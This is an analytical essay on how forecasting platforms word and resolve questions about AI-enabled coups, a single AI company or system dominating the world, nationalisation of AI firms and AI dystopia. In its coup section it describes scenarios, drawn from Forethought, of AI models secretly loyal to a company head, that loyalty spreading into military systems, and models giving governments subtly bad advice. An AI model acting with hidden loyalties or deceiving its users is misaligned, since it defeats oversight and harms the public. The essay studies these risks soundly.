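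The Manifold market stood at 34% with five traders in an undated reading, while Metaculus' question of the same name stood at 7.9% with 16 forecasters in January 2025. Too few people took part for the gap to be informative. The criteria are a bigger problem, because none of the five events requires anyone to gain power. The question's background text mentions that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 over possible financial crime. If software had done that and kept the accounts frozen for a year, the question could have come close to resolving Yes because of an overcautious fraud filter. A commenter on Manifold objected that "administrative disempowerment" sounded more like an AI taking over a national government.

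Question writers have tried to tie other kinds of events to AI. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* counts aggression between states only if it is "explicitly due to" the target's advances in AI, and stood at 59% with ten traders in an undated reading. That test works if the aggressor announces a motive, as governments often do when they threaten each other, but coup plotters have strong reasons to hide their methods. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes one on an "AI-enabled cyber-attack" that seriously disrupts infrastructure in a G20 country, which the crowd put at 15% in early 2026. A coup question would need the same "AI-enabled" condition, which is the hardest part to check.

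### Writing the question

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes a coup staged by one person or a very small group using AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. The report identifies three risk factors, which matter for the wording of a forecasting question because they would leave different evidence.

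AI systems might be openly loyal to the head of an institution, in which case outsiders could see who gives the orders. They might instead be secretly loyal to someone and designed to pass inspection. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan, persuade or hack. The AI's strategic advice might leave no trace outside the developer's own logs, and the head of the developer might be the person plotting the coup.

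A question on an AI-enabled coup would first need to define a coup. The Cline Center's definition suits such a question better than RAND's because it covers company heads as well as presidents and generals. Counting failed attempts as well as successes would also help, because a failed coup leaves prosecutors and journalists free to investigate.

The question also needs to specify which countries it covers. The Cline Center's registry lists 441 successful coups and 346 failed attempts from 1945 to 2022, or about ten a year worldwide. Even at half that rate, a question covering every country until 2036 would include more than 40 coups and attempts, and at least one would surely involve some use of AI. Restricting the question to G20 countries removes most of these cases and keeps the states where a seizure of power would matter most to the rest of the world.

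The question would also need to define AI's part in the coup. It could require that AI did particular jobs that plotters have always needed people for, which can be checked. This is also close to Forethought's main worry, because even dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who could refuse. Whether the coup would have failed without AI is a more direct test, but it can't be checked, since plotters who lacked loyal drones might have found loyal soldiers.

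The question also needs a resolver and plenty of time. The Cline Center took nearly two years to finish classifying an attack that happened on live television. In case the center stops updating its registry, the question can borrow the "resolution council" from *AI safety forecasting questions*, a panel that gives its best judgement where no published source will settle the matter. A draft might read:

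> Before 1 January 2036, will anyone attempt or complete a coup in a G20 country using AI systems for work that the plotters would otherwise have needed people to do? The question resolves Yes if (1) the Cline Center lists the event as an attempted or successful coup that began before the deadline, and (2) a court, a legislative inquiry, or three large news organisations based in different countries report evidence that AI systems acted for the plotters without a person approving each action. The AI systems must have used or threatened armed force, disabled or taken over military or government systems, or carried out orders in place of soldiers or officials who had refused or whom the plotters had dismissed. AI that only gave advice, wrote texts or spread propaganda does not count. Evidence published before 1 January 2038 counts. If the Cline Center no longer updates its registry, a panel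 of five people, named when the question opens, decides by majority vote whether the first condition is met.

### Three cases

Suppose an elected president replaces much of the civil service with AI systems that put presidential orders first, then uses them to govern in defiance of the legislature. The Cline Center would probably call this an auto-coup, and the dismissals would be public, so the draft question would resolve Yes. But in a similar Forethought scenario, the president announces the plan openly, officials resign in protest, and the judiciary lets it proceed. The president may have done nothing illegal up to that point, and the question would stay open until the president illegally overrode another branch. If the courts kept approving each step, it might never resolve Yes.

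The draft would also count cases that Forethought doesn't have in mind. A large military junta that sent a few autonomous drones along with 20,000 willing soldiers would meet both conditions, even though AI hardly mattered. A limit on the number of armed people taking part would exclude the junta, but it would lead to disputes over how many took part.

A company whose AI models are secretly loyal to its head is a harder case. In Forethought's account, the head has AI systems build that loyalty into the next generation, which passes it on until the armed forces are running on compromised systems. Nothing in the draft would resolve during those years. If robots then surrounded the seat of government on the head's orders, the Cline Center could record a dissident coup, and the draft would then resolve Yes. RAND's wording would give No unless someone inside the state was involved. Investigators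 might not be able to tell whether the robots had a planted loyalty or the head had hacked them shortly beforehand, but the draft counts both, so this wouldn't affect the resolution.

But the chief may not need robots to take power. Secretly loyal models could give a government's staff slightly bad advice for years while helping the chief win contracts and choose ministers. The draft question would then resolve No even if the chief ended up running the country. A separate question could cover whether an independent audit will find a secret loyalty in a widely used model. A low forecast would be ambiguous, though, because forecasters might think that such loyalties are rare or that auditors are unlikely to find them.

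In the last case, a government uses AI-assisted surveillance, propaganda and legal advice to weaken its courts, press and opposition over ten years, and no single day stands out. Forethought treats such backsliding as one way AI could lead to a seizure of power. The draft question would resolve No, because the Cline Center's definition requires a sudden event. Dropping that requirement would turn the question into one about democracy indices, and the resolver would have to judge how much of a ten-year decline was due to AI.

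The table compares the draft with a looser and a stricter test of AI's part, keeping the Cline Center's definition of a coup throughout.

| Test of AI's part | President with loyal AI | Company head with secretly loyal AI | Slow loss of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: major news outlets say AI played a significant role | Yes, once the president breaks the law | Yes, once the chief acts openly | No |
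| Draft: AI did a listed job in place of people | Yes, once the president breaks the law | Yes, if AI uses force or takes over state systems | No |
| Stricter: an official inquiry finds the coup would have failed without AI | Probably No | Yes only if the inquiry can rule out other routes to power | No |

The definition of "AI-enabled" can change a forecast more than most news would. In an invented example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance to some coup attempt in a G20 country before the deadline. They might also give a 25% chance to an attempt in which the press reports that AI played a significant role, 5% to one in which investigators show that AI did a job listed in the question, and 1% to one in which an inquiry finds that AI was indispensable. These forecasts don't conflict, and a journalist could report any of the last three as "the chance of an AI-enabled coup".

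Question writers can avoid the attribution problem by making AI a condition of the forecast instead of part of the event. Metaculus has done this with a different suspected cause. Six forecasters gave a 24% chance of a successful coup in Africa or Latin America by February 2026 if the United States attacked Venezuela before the new year, and 14% if it didn't. The attack happened, so the first forecast counted and Metaculus annulled the second. With a similar pair of questions on coup attempts in G20 countries, with and without rapid AI progress by 2030, the resolver wouldn't have to examine the plotters' software. Forecasters would have to judge AI's influence instead, and a gap between their two answers could again reflect great-power rivalry or some other common cause.

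## Questions on one company, state or AI system dominating the world

Crowd forecasts that AI will lead to one company, state or AI system dominating the world range from 3% to 64%. Much of that spread comes from the wording of the questions, which differ on who would dominate, how far ahead they must be, and what must happen before the question applies.

### Half of the world's output

Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) uses an economic test for a "singleton", the philosophers' word for a single power that no rival can challenge. According to criteria quoted in a forum comment by Jacob Pfau, an AI alignment researcher, the question resolves Yes if, within five years of the first transformative AI, more than half of world economic output can be "attributed to the single most powerful AI system". To count as transformative, AI must bring economic growth to 20–30%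 a year.

That test is hard to meet. At 20% growth a year, the world economy would be about 2.5 times as large after five years, and output added since the start would make up 60% of the total. If existing output continued unchanged, one AI system would have to produce five-sixths of the added output to account for half of the total. At 30% growth, it would need a little over two-thirds. A system that also took over work people do now would get there sooner, but its rivals would still have to stay far behind.

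The economic test is also a poor measure of whether a singleton exists. Under the EA Forum's entry on singletons, which cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, humanity need only behave roughly like a coherent agent. A world government that used many competing AI systems would fit that description, yet the question would resolve No. If most of the world's firms licensed the same AI model, the question could resolve Yes even though no one ruled the world.

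Metaculus' administrators would have to decide how much revenue to attribute to an AI system. If an AI designs a drug, a factory makes it and a hospital charges for the treatment, no statistical office can tell them the AI's share. They would also have to decide whether a million copies of a model, or two successive versions of it, count as one system. Pfau guessed that fewer than 5% of Polymarket's markets resolve contentiously but thought the AI questions on Manifold and Metaculus were a lot worse.

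Forecasting will also close about five years before the crowd expects the triggering event. It closes at the start of 2035, and Metaculus plans to resolve the question at the start of 2050. On a separate question about when transformative AI will arrive, the median of 169 forecasters was May 2040, according to a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026.

As Pfau quotes the question, it resolves No for every outcome other than the one described. Read literally, that includes transformative AI never arriving. A forecaster who thinks transformative AI has a two-thirds chance of arriving in time, and a singleton a 45% chance if it does, would enter 30% on this reading. On the more natural reading, which assumes that transformative AI arrives, the same forecaster would enter 45%. Some of the disagreement between forecasters may therefore come from how they read the question rather than from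 their views about AI.

### What a fall from 50% to 33% can mean

In October 2024, the community prediction on Metaculus's singleton question was 50%, with 54 forecasters. It was still 50% in February 2025, but by November it had dropped to 33%, with 59 forecasters. In a comment, Pfau cited an undated community prediction of 45% as support for the view that nobody can yet rule out a multipolar world, one with several competing powers.

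Five newcomers could have caused the crowd's estimate to fall by a third within a year. If all forecasts counted equally, five new forecasts near zero would move the median down by only two or three places in the ranking, or roughly six points, since the middle half of the October 2024 forecasts ran from 17% to 74%. But Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight. It weights the nth forecast, counting from the oldest, in proportion to e^√n, so the latest five of 59 have nearly a third of the total weight. A quarter of the weight was already at 17% or below, so five low newcomers could have produced the whole fall, and more, without anybody else changing their mind.

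Alternatively, the newcomers may have made little difference while a few earlier forecasters revised their numbers. Some old forecasts may also have expired. By default, a forecast expires after a tenth of the question's lifetime, which is about thirteen months for a question open for eleven years, so anyone who answered in 2023 and never updated their forecast had probably dropped out of the median by late 2025. The figure of 59 seems to include everyone who ever took part, so the number of active forecasts behind the 33% could be much smaller.

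The lower median of 33% suggests that the most recent forecasters thought a singleton less likely than the earlier crowd did. It can't show that opinion in general changed, and there is no reason to look for news that changed it. The range from 17% to 74% deserves more attention than either median, because people who disagree that much haven't settled on 50% or 33%.

### A test based on the order of events

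Isaac King's Manifold market, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, resolves Yes if the first superintelligence (AI vastly more intelligent than people across many fields) becomes more powerful than any single government before anyone creates another. It resolves No if a second superintelligence arrives first. The criteria do not use economic statistics.

The prediction comes from a list by Jacy Anthis. King resolves the market by personal judgement, guided by Anthis's clarifications, so that Anthis would feel comfortable betting on it. Under one clarification, an AI with superhuman ability in a single field doesn't count, because King would otherwise need exceptions for existing systems. A commenter replied that several superintelligences might appear with different strengths, none broad enough to dominate. Anthis agreed that such specialisation affects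 the odds.

King's market stood at 64% in both April and December 2025. It had 18 traders and 321 units of play money in total trading on both dates, so apparently nobody had traded in between, and the unchanged price isn't evidence of steady opinion. The market also seems due to stay open until 2300, so a trader who thinks 64% is too high has very little reason to correct it.

Even with more trading, the 64% on King's market could be compatible with Metaculus' 33%. An AI could become more powerful than any one government while producing a small share of the world's goods and without being able to defeat an alliance of governments. Its lead might also be short. If the first superintelligence became more powerful than every government in six months and a rival appeared in the seventh, King's market would resolve Yes, even if the two then shared the world economy.

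### The "Five Years After AGI" series

Unlike the previous two questions, two in Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) require a company to be in charge. The series has 33 questions and opened in July 2024. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Metaculus launched the series as an experimental "focus week", in which users would try to make progress together on one large topic.

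Will Aldred, who worked at Metaculus at the time, explained the choice of topic in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*. Aldred wrote that the leaders of AI companies talked freely about scientific advances but seemed deliberately vague about how much power their companies would have. Aldred especially wanted written comments because forecasters have less of a track record over such long periods. Aldred would basically defer to the community prediction on short-term geopolitical questions, but would first examine the forecasters' reasoning on some long-term ones. Aldred left Metaculus soon afterwards, which made a planned follow-up essay contest less likely.

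Forecasters are to assume that AGI has not caused human extinction unless a question indicates otherwise. This assumption makes questions about poverty or company power answerable, but the futures it excludes may not be a random sample. If one AI system getting far ahead of the rest is the most likely route to extinction, the assumption removes some of the futures in which a single company would have dominated. Aldred put the chance of doom at around 60%, which would mean the series covers the less likely part of the future.

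When the five years begin depends on the definition of AGI, and Metaculus has two long-running questions that define it differently. In October 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system (about 1,800 forecasters) and November 2030 for a "general" one (about 1,900). The series appears to use the stricter definition, which requires, among other things, a single system that can pass a two-hour conversation test with hostile judges and build a complicated model car from instructions. Based on these medians, the five years would end in late 2035 under the stricter definition and in late 2032 under the weaker one.

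Metaculus plans to resolve both company questions on 1 January 2036. The five years after AGI will be over by then only if AGI arrives before 2031, which the crowd gives about an even chance. If AGI arrives later, Metaculus will have to move the date or annul the questions.

### One company on top

Community predictions have stayed at 10% or below for both Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate* (2024), which is about the world economy, and Aldred's *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024).

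| Question | Date | Forecasters | Community prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI company dominates the world economy | December 2024 | 54 | 7% |
| One AI company dominates the world economy | July 2025 | 58 | 3% |
| One AI company dominates the world economy | November 2025 | 70 | 6% |
| An AI company is a military power | Early 2025 | 55 | 10% |
| An AI company is a military power | November 2025 | 59 | 6% |

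The dip to 3% is probably noise, because the spread of forecasts hardly changed while the median halved. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 2% to 16% in December 2024 and, according to Metaculus, from 1% to 14% in July 2025. The fall in the military forecast may also be noise, since the middle half on Metaculus ran from 5% to 26% in early 2025, a range that includes the later 6%.

A minority of forecasters also gave much higher probabilities than the medians. In an early reading on Metaculus, with 32 forecasters, the median for economic dominance was 7% but the mean was 14.1%. For example, 27 of them could have averaged 6% and the other five 58%.

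The threshold for dominance matters here as well. A company might dominate the world economy by producing half of its output, or by selling the AI that most other companies need. "Military power" is just as broad a term, since it can mean having an army or having one that no state can resist. Around 1800, the East India Company had a larger army than Britain and conquered much of India, but it didn't rule the world and eventually lost its territory to the British state.

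Another question in the series concerns a "windfall clause", an advance promise by an AI company to share extremely large profits. In October 2026, 41 forecasters gave a 1% chance that one would have come into effect by five years after AGI, compared with a 6% chance of economic dominance. A clause can take effect only if a company has signed one and then makes enough money to trigger it, so the low forecast could mean that forecasters doubt either the promises or the profits.

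### Who would hold the technology

A company could build the most powerful AI and then lose control of it to a government. On Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), which also counts AI projects, 82 forecasters put the chance of a takeover before 2029 at 20% in November 2025. By June 2026 the forecast was 23%, with 111 forecasters. Because the question covers any US AI company, control of one small contractor might be enough for it to resolve as yes.

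Traders on Kalshi gave higher odds over a longer period. Their contract pays out if the government takes "operational control" of a private AI company or project before 2030. Octagon AI, a site that analyses prediction markets, reports that the price fell from 43% to 34% on 16 April 2026 and jumped back to 43% two days later, and it found no news to explain the jump. The extra year accounts for part of the gap with Metaculus. If the yearly risk is constant, Metaculus's 23% chance by the end of 2028 becomes about 31% by the end of 2029, close to the lower Kalshi price.

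Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* resolves yes if the federal government assumes "ownership or control" of a leading laboratory such as OpenAI. It stood at 23% in an undated reading, with nine traders. Metaculus' number is the same, but Manifold's question is stricter in that the laboratory has to be a major one. It may also be looser, because ownership without control would count.

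A government could plausibly own part of an AI company without controlling it. Fortune (2026) reported in June on the prospect of American taxpayers becoming shareholders in AI companies, following a series of government deals with firms such as the chipmaker Intel. A small stake would give the government a share of any profits without letting it decide what the company's models do. A resolver who interpreted "ownership" loosely could still count such a stake.

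Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has more careful rules, which separate "hard" from "soft" nationalization. Comprehensive government control is one way to qualify as hard nationalization, for example when most of four conditions hold: staff become federal employees with security clearances, the government appoints or approves executives, it owns and classifies all the research, and it is the only legal distributor of the products. Soft nationalization requires measures from at least two of three categories of federal oversight. Placing permanent government liaisons with broad authority inside the company would satisfy one category. Soft nationalization could leave the founders running the company day to day, so a forecast of "nationalization" that includes it does not measure how likely the state is to take the technology for itself.

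A government could also build AGI in its own project. In October 2026, 97 Metaculus forecasters gave an 11% chance that the group behind the first AGI will be part of a government project, and 129 gave an 87% chance that it will belong to a for-profit corporation. These add up to 98%, which suggests that forecasters treat them as alternatives, although a company under a government contract might be both. The crowd does expect governments to try, and the median forecast among 91 forecasters was that an AGI effort on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo projects would launch in February 2028.

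Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, report a much higher estimate from a workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The participants first looked at how often the government had led comparable inventions, such as the computer and the atomic bomb. They then put the chance that a US government-led project builds and acquires the first advanced AI at 34%, with the forecasters averaging 28% and the experts 40%. The estimate assumes that this level of AI, which the report calls AIR-10, first appears in the United States by 2035. The average 90% confidence interval ran from 11%, the same as Metaculus' forecast, to 61%.

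The workshop's breakdown explains some of the difference. Of the 34 points, 14 came from a government-led consortium and 9 from a single private contractor, both of which a Metaculus forecaster might well classify as a "for-profit corporation". Only 4 points came from a government laboratory, 4 from a nationalized company and 3 from legal compulsion of a private one. If the government did lead, participants gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control the project. Multiplying that by 34% gives about a 16% chance that advanced AI would start out under military or intelligence control, provided it first appears in America by 2035. Such control would give the technology to people who already command armed force, though it would fall far short of world domination.

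### Why 33% and 6% can both be right

The forecasts are 33% for a singleton and 6% for a dominant AI company. Some forecasters probably expect a government, or an AI that answers to nobody, to dominate. The singleton question doesn't limit who controls the leading system, so the owner could be a state or a coalition of states. The 6% covers only companies, and presumably excludes a company whose AI the government had seized.

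The conditions differ at least as much as the owners do. The singleton question is about a world where AI has raised economic growth to 20% a year or more. Forecasters on the AGI series expect much slower growth. In October 2026, the median of 35 forecasts for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, with the middle half between 3.4% and 11.6%. In their view, AGI will probably arrive years before AI becomes transformative in the singleton question's sense, if AI ever does.

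For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give a 20% chance that growth reaches the transformative level soon after AGI, and a one-in-three chance of a singleton if it does. That makes a singleton about 7% likely within the period the company question covers. If a company controls the leading system in most of those cases, the forecaster can answer 33% on the singleton question and 6% on the company question without expecting any government to take over.

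The 33% and 6% forecasts would be much harder to reconcile if the two questions had the same trigger and the same threshold. The crowd gives an 87% chance that a for-profit corporation will build the first AGI, so a 33% chance that one AI system produces half of world output would seem to imply a chance well above 6% that one company does. To hold both forecasts, forecasters would have to expect most of those companies to lose control of their systems to a state or to the systems themselves.

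### From a conditional number to an unconditional one

A headline that gave a 6% chance of an AI company dominating the world economy would leave out both of the question's conditions, that AGI arrives and that it doesn't wipe out humanity. To get the plain probability that this happens by the end of 2035, a forecaster has to multiply the 6% by the chance that both conditions hold:

P(AGI by the end of 2030) × P(no extinction, given AGI) × P(dominance, given both)

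The median date for AGI was November 2030, so the first factor is about 50%. The crowd put extinction within five years of AGI at 1%, so the second factor is 99%, although the 1% figure has its own problems. The result is 0.50 × 0.99 × 0.06, or about 3%. More precision isn't justified because the calculation combines readings from October 2026 with a company forecast from November 2025.

| Assumption changed | Calculation | Result |
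|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 × 0.99 × 0.06 | 3.0% |
| Extinction risk of 60%, as in Aldred's estimate of doom | 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.06 | 1.2% |
| Dominance twice as likely if AGI comes early | 0.50 × 0.99 × 0.12 | 5.9% |

The last row matters because the 6% is an average over every date at which AGI might arrive, while the calculation uses only the early ones. Multiplying by 6% therefore assumes that the date doesn't affect the probability, but it might. If AGI arrives by 2030, it could develop so quickly that one company is well ahead of competitors and regulators, or it could arrive while half a dozen companies are still about equally advanced.

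The product also leaves out the chance that a company dominates the world economy without AGI. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2030, and a 0.5% chance of such dominance in that case, should add 0.25 percentage points.

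## Questions on worldwide dictatorship and an AI dystopia

The questions on dominance don't cover how the dominant power would treat everyone else. Metaculus and Manifold don't seem to have a question on how likely it is that most of humanity will live under totalitarian rule. They have asked about similar outcomes, such as a world government or a decline in the share of people who live in democracies. They have also asked about an "AI-Dystopia". In 2025, Metaculus forecasters put its probability at about 25%.

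### The question nobody has posed

Years ago, Michael Aird, who keeps a database of published estimates of existential risk, suggested that Metaculus cover authoritarianism and dystopias. Aird gave them as examples of neglected risks in a forum thread called *What important questions are missing from Metaculus?* The suggested topics included how likely an existing authoritarian regime is to spread across the world or last indefinitely, and how likely each type of dystopia is to arise and then persist. Apparently nobody turned these topics into questions with resolution criteria.

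Part of the difficulty is the time involved. *Stable totalitarianism*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a totalitarian regime that lasts many millennia or even forever, and no platform could resolve a question about that. One Manifold market has the phrase in its title, *Will stable-totalitarianism prevention get $10m+ from EA funders before 2030?*, but it is about charitable grants. One trader bet on Yes because "10 mil is nothing", which has no bearing on how likely totalitarianism is.

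The closest question on how long a regime can last is Metaculus' *Will the Communist Party of China continuously control the Chinese government*, which runs until 2100. In an undated reading, 24 forecasters put the probability at 25%, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 9% to 41%. If the party's risk of losing power is the same every year, a 25% chance of surviving another 75 years implies a yearly risk of about 1.8%. At that rate, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about one in 100 million.

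Totalitarianism could therefore be stable only if something brought the yearly risk of collapse close to zero. 80,000 Hours argues that future technology could do this by helping rulers overcome the outside enemies, internal resistance and changes in values that ended earlier regimes. A question that closes in 2100 can't test this, because a party could survive until then by luck.

### One government over 80% of the world

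The threshold is much clearer in Metaculus' *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?*. In December 2024, 145 forecasters put the probability at 6%, with the middle half of forecasts between 2% and 17%. By September 2025, the probability was 7%, with 147 forecasters. India, the most populous country, has less than 18% of the world's people, so a Yes would require a government with more than four times India's share.

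Such a state might not be totalitarian, and two documents treat world government as something that could turn out well or badly. Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, a report on a tournament with forecasts up to 100 years ahead, raises the possibility of global governance and far fewer sovereign states by 2122, but still expects a time of "great advancement and possibility". Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how the first project to build AGI could become a world government. It tentatively concludes that a government should lead the project, partly because corporate governance was not designed to control political power.

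However, the question would resolve No in a world divided among three totalitarian superstates, as in Orwell's *1984*, or among nearly two hundred separate dictatorships that all used the same AI surveillance system.

A forecaster who gives 6% to the question can't consistently give more than 6% to a totalitarian state governing 80% of humanity and the economy by 2100, because any such state would resolve the question Yes. If the forecaster thinks a world government would have a 50% chance of being totalitarian, the figure is 3%. This limit doesn't apply to tyranny divided among several states, or to a company or AI system that dominates the world without formally governing it.

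### How much democracy after AGI

Aldred's *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (2024) is in the same Metaculus series as the questions on AI companies, so it assumes that AGI has arrived and has not wiped out humanity. In November 2025, the median of 36 forecasters was 13%. The title doesn't make clear what the percentage measures, and depending on that, 13% could be a forecast of disaster or of almost no change.

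The post-AGI forecast most likely refers to the share of the world's people who live in liberal democracies, the highest of V-Dem's four categories. Metaculus' *How many people will be living in liberal democracies in the world* resolved at 1.05 billion for 2023, or about 13% of the world's population. The match with the forecast could be a coincidence, but the forecast would be very strange if it used a broader measure. V-Dem counts 26% of people as living in a democracy of any kind, so a fall to 13% would halve that share. EIU's figure for 2023 was 45.4%, according to Manifold's *Will half of the world’s population or more live in democracies*, where six traders gave a 21% chance that the share reaches half before 2030. A fall from 45.4% to 13% would cut the share by more than two-thirds.

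Metaculus forecasters don't seem to expect a collapse like that. On Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021), the median of 29 forecasters for 2040 was 52.5%. Metaculus' AGI forecasts imply that the five years would end around 2035. If both questions used the broader measure, the crowd would be expecting the share of people living in democracies to fall to 13% and then recover to over 50% within about five years.

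If the forecast refers to the share of the world's population living in liberal democracies, the median forecaster expected AGI to leave that share roughly where it was in 2023. V-Dem has since downgraded the United States. Removing about 340 million Americans from the 2023 total lowers the share to about 9%, so a forecast of 13% would now imply a partial recovery.

Any measure based on population can jump when one large country changes category. The share of people living in electoral or liberal democracies fell from almost half in 2016 to just over a quarter, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. Much of that drop came from V-Dem's reclassification of India.

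The Metaculus forecast also varied widely, with the middle half running from 8% to 34% among 31 forecasters. By November 2025, the upper end had fallen to 25%. Even at 8%, hundreds of millions of people would live in liberal democracies, so most of the forecast is far from worldwide dictatorship.

The earlier question on liberal democracies extends much further, to 2122. Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that fewer than 123 million people (about the population of Japan today) will live in liberal democracies that year, and a 25% chance that more than 4 billion will. A number that low could mean a global tyranny, but it could also mean human extinction or a world of fairly elected governments with weak courts. The tournament offered accuracy prizes only for the one-year and three-year forecasts, and Metaculus paid for good comments on the longer ones.

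### Five worlds, one of them a dystopia

The largest crowd to forecast anything like an AI tyranny answered a question based on *Five Worlds of AI*, a blog post by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak. The post describes five possible futures without giving any probabilities. In "AI-Fizzle", AI stalls and disappoints people, much as nuclear power did. In "Futurama", AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, while remaining a tool and doing much more good than harm. In "Singularia", self-improving AIs act like benevolent gods toward people, and in "Paperclipalypse" such AIs cause human extinction.

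"AI-Dystopia" starts from technical assumptions similar to Futurama's, but AI changes society markedly for the worse. Governments and companies greatly increase surveillance. Huge numbers of people lose their jobs while a tiny elite grows rich, and existing inequalities and biases become entrenched. The harm closest to an AI-enabled coup is that people lose the ability to refuse or subvert orders, which the post calls "a central tool against oppression".

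Aaronson and Barak don't say how many of these harms a world must have to qualify as an AI-Dystopia. A country with free elections, mass unemployment and a handful of trillionaires might count, even if nobody had seized power. The category also excludes some dictatorships, such as one in a world where AI had fizzled, or one that used AI far more powerful than Futurama and AI-Dystopia assume. The probability of dictatorship could therefore be higher than a forecast for AI-Dystopia.

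The five worlds can also overlap. The post borrows its format from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that corresponded to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures. AI's effects don't divide as neatly, and Aaronson and Barak accept that humanity could live in a mixture of worlds or move from one to another. They also accept that some people might call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia. A forecaster who puts 25% on AI-Dystopia is therefore predicting both what will happen and how people will label it.

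On one Manifold market, a trader asked whether "great harm" meant something like a more addictive TikTok or a near-extinction. A reply offered four examples written by ChatGPT: mass unemployment, a surveillance state, disinformation and AI-designed bioweapons. Only the surveillance state is clearly a form of dictatorship. The reply offered these examples on the assumption that AI did too little good to make up for them, so a surveillance state whose AI cured most diseases might not count. Another trader asked whether growing inequality and concentrated power would qualify, but apparently got no answer.

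Other questions also combine power with wealth. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Impact of AI has significantly, and discontinuously, increased the concentration* requires a sharp increase in the concentration of either power or wealth, and its author decides whether that has happened. Its probability for 2030 was 69% in an undated reading, with only one trader.

### Why Metaculus has 25% and Manifold 9%

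Two Manifold markets use the same five worlds as Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). Manifold's moderators will resolve *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, which reproduces the full descriptions. A user called tailcalled runs *Which AI future will we get?*, which summarizes each world in one line and refers to the original post. Both markets run until 2150, while Metaculus plans to resolve its question at the start of 2050.

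| Reading | AI-Fizzle | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2025, 220 forecasters | 12% | 27.1% | 22.9% | 19.9% | 18.1% |
| Metaculus, 2025, 230 forecasters | 11.8% | 27.1% | 24.7% | 20% | 16.5% |
| Manifold, moderators' market, April 2025, 73 traders | 10% | 30% | 10% | 43% | 7% |
| Manifold, moderators' market, later, 77 traders | 10% | 36% | 9% | 38% | 7% |
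| Manifold, tailcalled's market, September 2024, 44 traders | 5% | 18% | 31% | 23% | 22% |
| Manifold, tailcalled's market, January 2025, 51 traders | 20% | 22% | 9% | 33% | 16% |
| Manifold, tailcalled's market, August 2025, 55 traders | 0.7% | 38% | 18% | 34% | 9% |
| Manifold, tailcalled's market, later, 69 traders | 6% | 36% | 9% | 19% | 30% |

Thin trading explains much of the movement in tailcalled's market. Between September 2024 and January 2025, AI-Dystopia fell from 31% to 9% on about 620 units of play money, less than a new user's starting balance. It then doubled to 18% on about 350 more. Some of this movement occurred because the five prices have to add up to 100%. Traders cut AI-Fizzle from 20% to 0.7% over the same months, so the other four worlds had to gain about 19 points in total.

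The two markets now agree on 9% for AI-Dystopia, but this is weaker support for the number than it seems, because in the same readings they put extinction at 7% and 30%. A trader who noticed that the markets were duplicates joked about profiting from the difference "in 120 years". Manifold could check how much thin trading matters by examining its trade records, or by giving a few dozen users extra play money to spend on the two markets and seeing whether the prices converge.

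The different end dates may explain part of the gap between the platforms, since a dystopia in 2050 might be over by 2150. If no new dystopias began after 2050, a fall from 25% to 9% would mean that nearly two-thirds of them ended within a century. But extinction can't end, so its probability by 2150 must be at least as high as by 2050, and the moderators' market has 7% for 2150 while Metaculus had 16.5% for 2050. The people on the two platforms must therefore also disagree or be answering in different ways. Asking the same group about both years would test the effect of the dates.

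The questions also differ in who resolves them. Metaculus relies on its administrators and the moderators' market on whoever moderates Manifold in 2150, while tailcalled plans to use the market's own price as a guide. One trader predicted that an AI dystopia would force the market to resolve as Singularia, presumably because nobody would dare to deny that the regime was benevolent. A trader who believed this would pay less for AI-Dystopia. But Metaculus' administrators could face the same pressure, so the argument explains the gap only if Manifold's traders considered it more than Metaculus' forecasters did. A platform could test whether the choice of resolver affects forecasts by naming different resolvers to two randomly chosen groups.

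Neither platform gives people much reason to work hard on the question. Forecasters on Metaculus lose nothing by entering an honest forecast. According to a reply under an Astral Codex Ten post, the site encourages them to give their true beliefs even where events such as extinction distort the incentives. On Manifold, someone who gives AI-Dystopia a 25% chance can buy a share for 9 cents and expect it to pay 25 cents on average, but over 125 years that is a return of only about 0.8% a year. Few people would bother, and the creator of the moderators' market says that both 2050 and 2150 are too late for anyone seeking a profit. When somebody asked why anyone would buy Yes, another user suggested that buyers might expect the price to rise.

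This helps explain why a wrong price can last, but not why the price is too low, if it is, because an overpriced share would be just as unrewarding to sell. One user of the moderators' market had already set up a separate market to measure how heavily traders discount distant payoffs.

The way Metaculus combines forecasts may also matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) reported that Metaculus gave Paperclipalypse 11% by 2050 but human extinction from any cause only 1.5% by 2100. Its author, Scott Alexander, guessed that different forecasters had answered the two questions. Metaculus could check this by comparing the forecasts of people who answered both.

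But the same people could produce such a gap. Suppose each of five forecasters puts 80% on a different world and 5% on each of the other four. The median for every world is 5%. Those medians total only 25%, so a platform that scales them to 100% has to multiply each by four, which gives every world 20%. On a yes-or-no question about any one of the worlds, the same five people would have a median of 5%.

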